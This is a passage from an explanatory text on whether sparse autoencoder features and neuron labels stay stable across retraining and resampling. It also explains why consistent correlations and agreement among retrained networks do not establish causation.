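The studies used different models and matching rules, so size may not explain the whole difference. But they show that a large network can contain some features that almost always return and others that almost never do.

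Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely reappeared across runs had much less effect on the language model's predictions. As a group, these features covered similar directions in every run, so the autoencoders had apparently learned the same information but divided it differently among their features. A pattern is therefore not necessarily lost when its unit is missing from a new network, because several units may represent it together.

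When autoencoders were retrained on a language model with random weights, few features reappeared reliably, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Retraining therefore revealed a problem that the description scores did not show.

Good overall performance doesn't guarantee stable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with versions trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, 2% of features closely matched those of the full version at 5 million tokens and 29% did at 50 million, although reconstruction quality was already close to the full version's. Loose matches could be misleading, as when a feature for words about medical topics was matched to one for mathematical expressions and code.

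Explanations can also change while the network stays the same. Yan and colleagues resampled the test images 100 times and relabeled the neurons of one image classifier each time. One labeling method gave fairly consistent and concrete labels, while another gave more varied and abstract ones. They suggest reporting a set of likely labels instead of a single best one. An analyst could likewise list every version of a rule that appears often across resampled data sets.

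### What the checks cannot settle

If a pattern has the same sign in all three correlations, passes a test on new rows and appears with every seed, it is very likely a real association, but the input may still have no effect on the target. For example, the heavy cars from around 1970 all had high horsepower, but adding weight to one would not make its engine more powerful. Manufacturers probably gave heavy cars bigger engines because they were heavy, or built large cars for buyers who also wanted power.

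A cause missing from the data can produce the same result. Suppose an unrecorded variable u affects both the input, x = u + e₁, and the target, y = u + e₂, where u and the two noise terms are independent and each have variance 1. The correlation between x and y will be about 0.5 in any large sample, and controlling for the recorded variables can't remove it, even though changing x directly would not change y.

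Holding more variables fixed can make the result more misleading. In the earlier example of breakfast and diabetes, a partial correlation that held blood glucose fixed would make carbohydrates look protective.

Agreement among retrained networks doesn't help establish a cause, because they all learned from the same associations. Apicella and colleagues caution that similar importance scores don't even establish how the networks work internally. The most direct way to test a cause is to change the input and measure the target again. Chip engineers can often do this by setting the suspected conditions on a test bench in random order. Someone studying a past election has to rely on assumptions about the causes instead.
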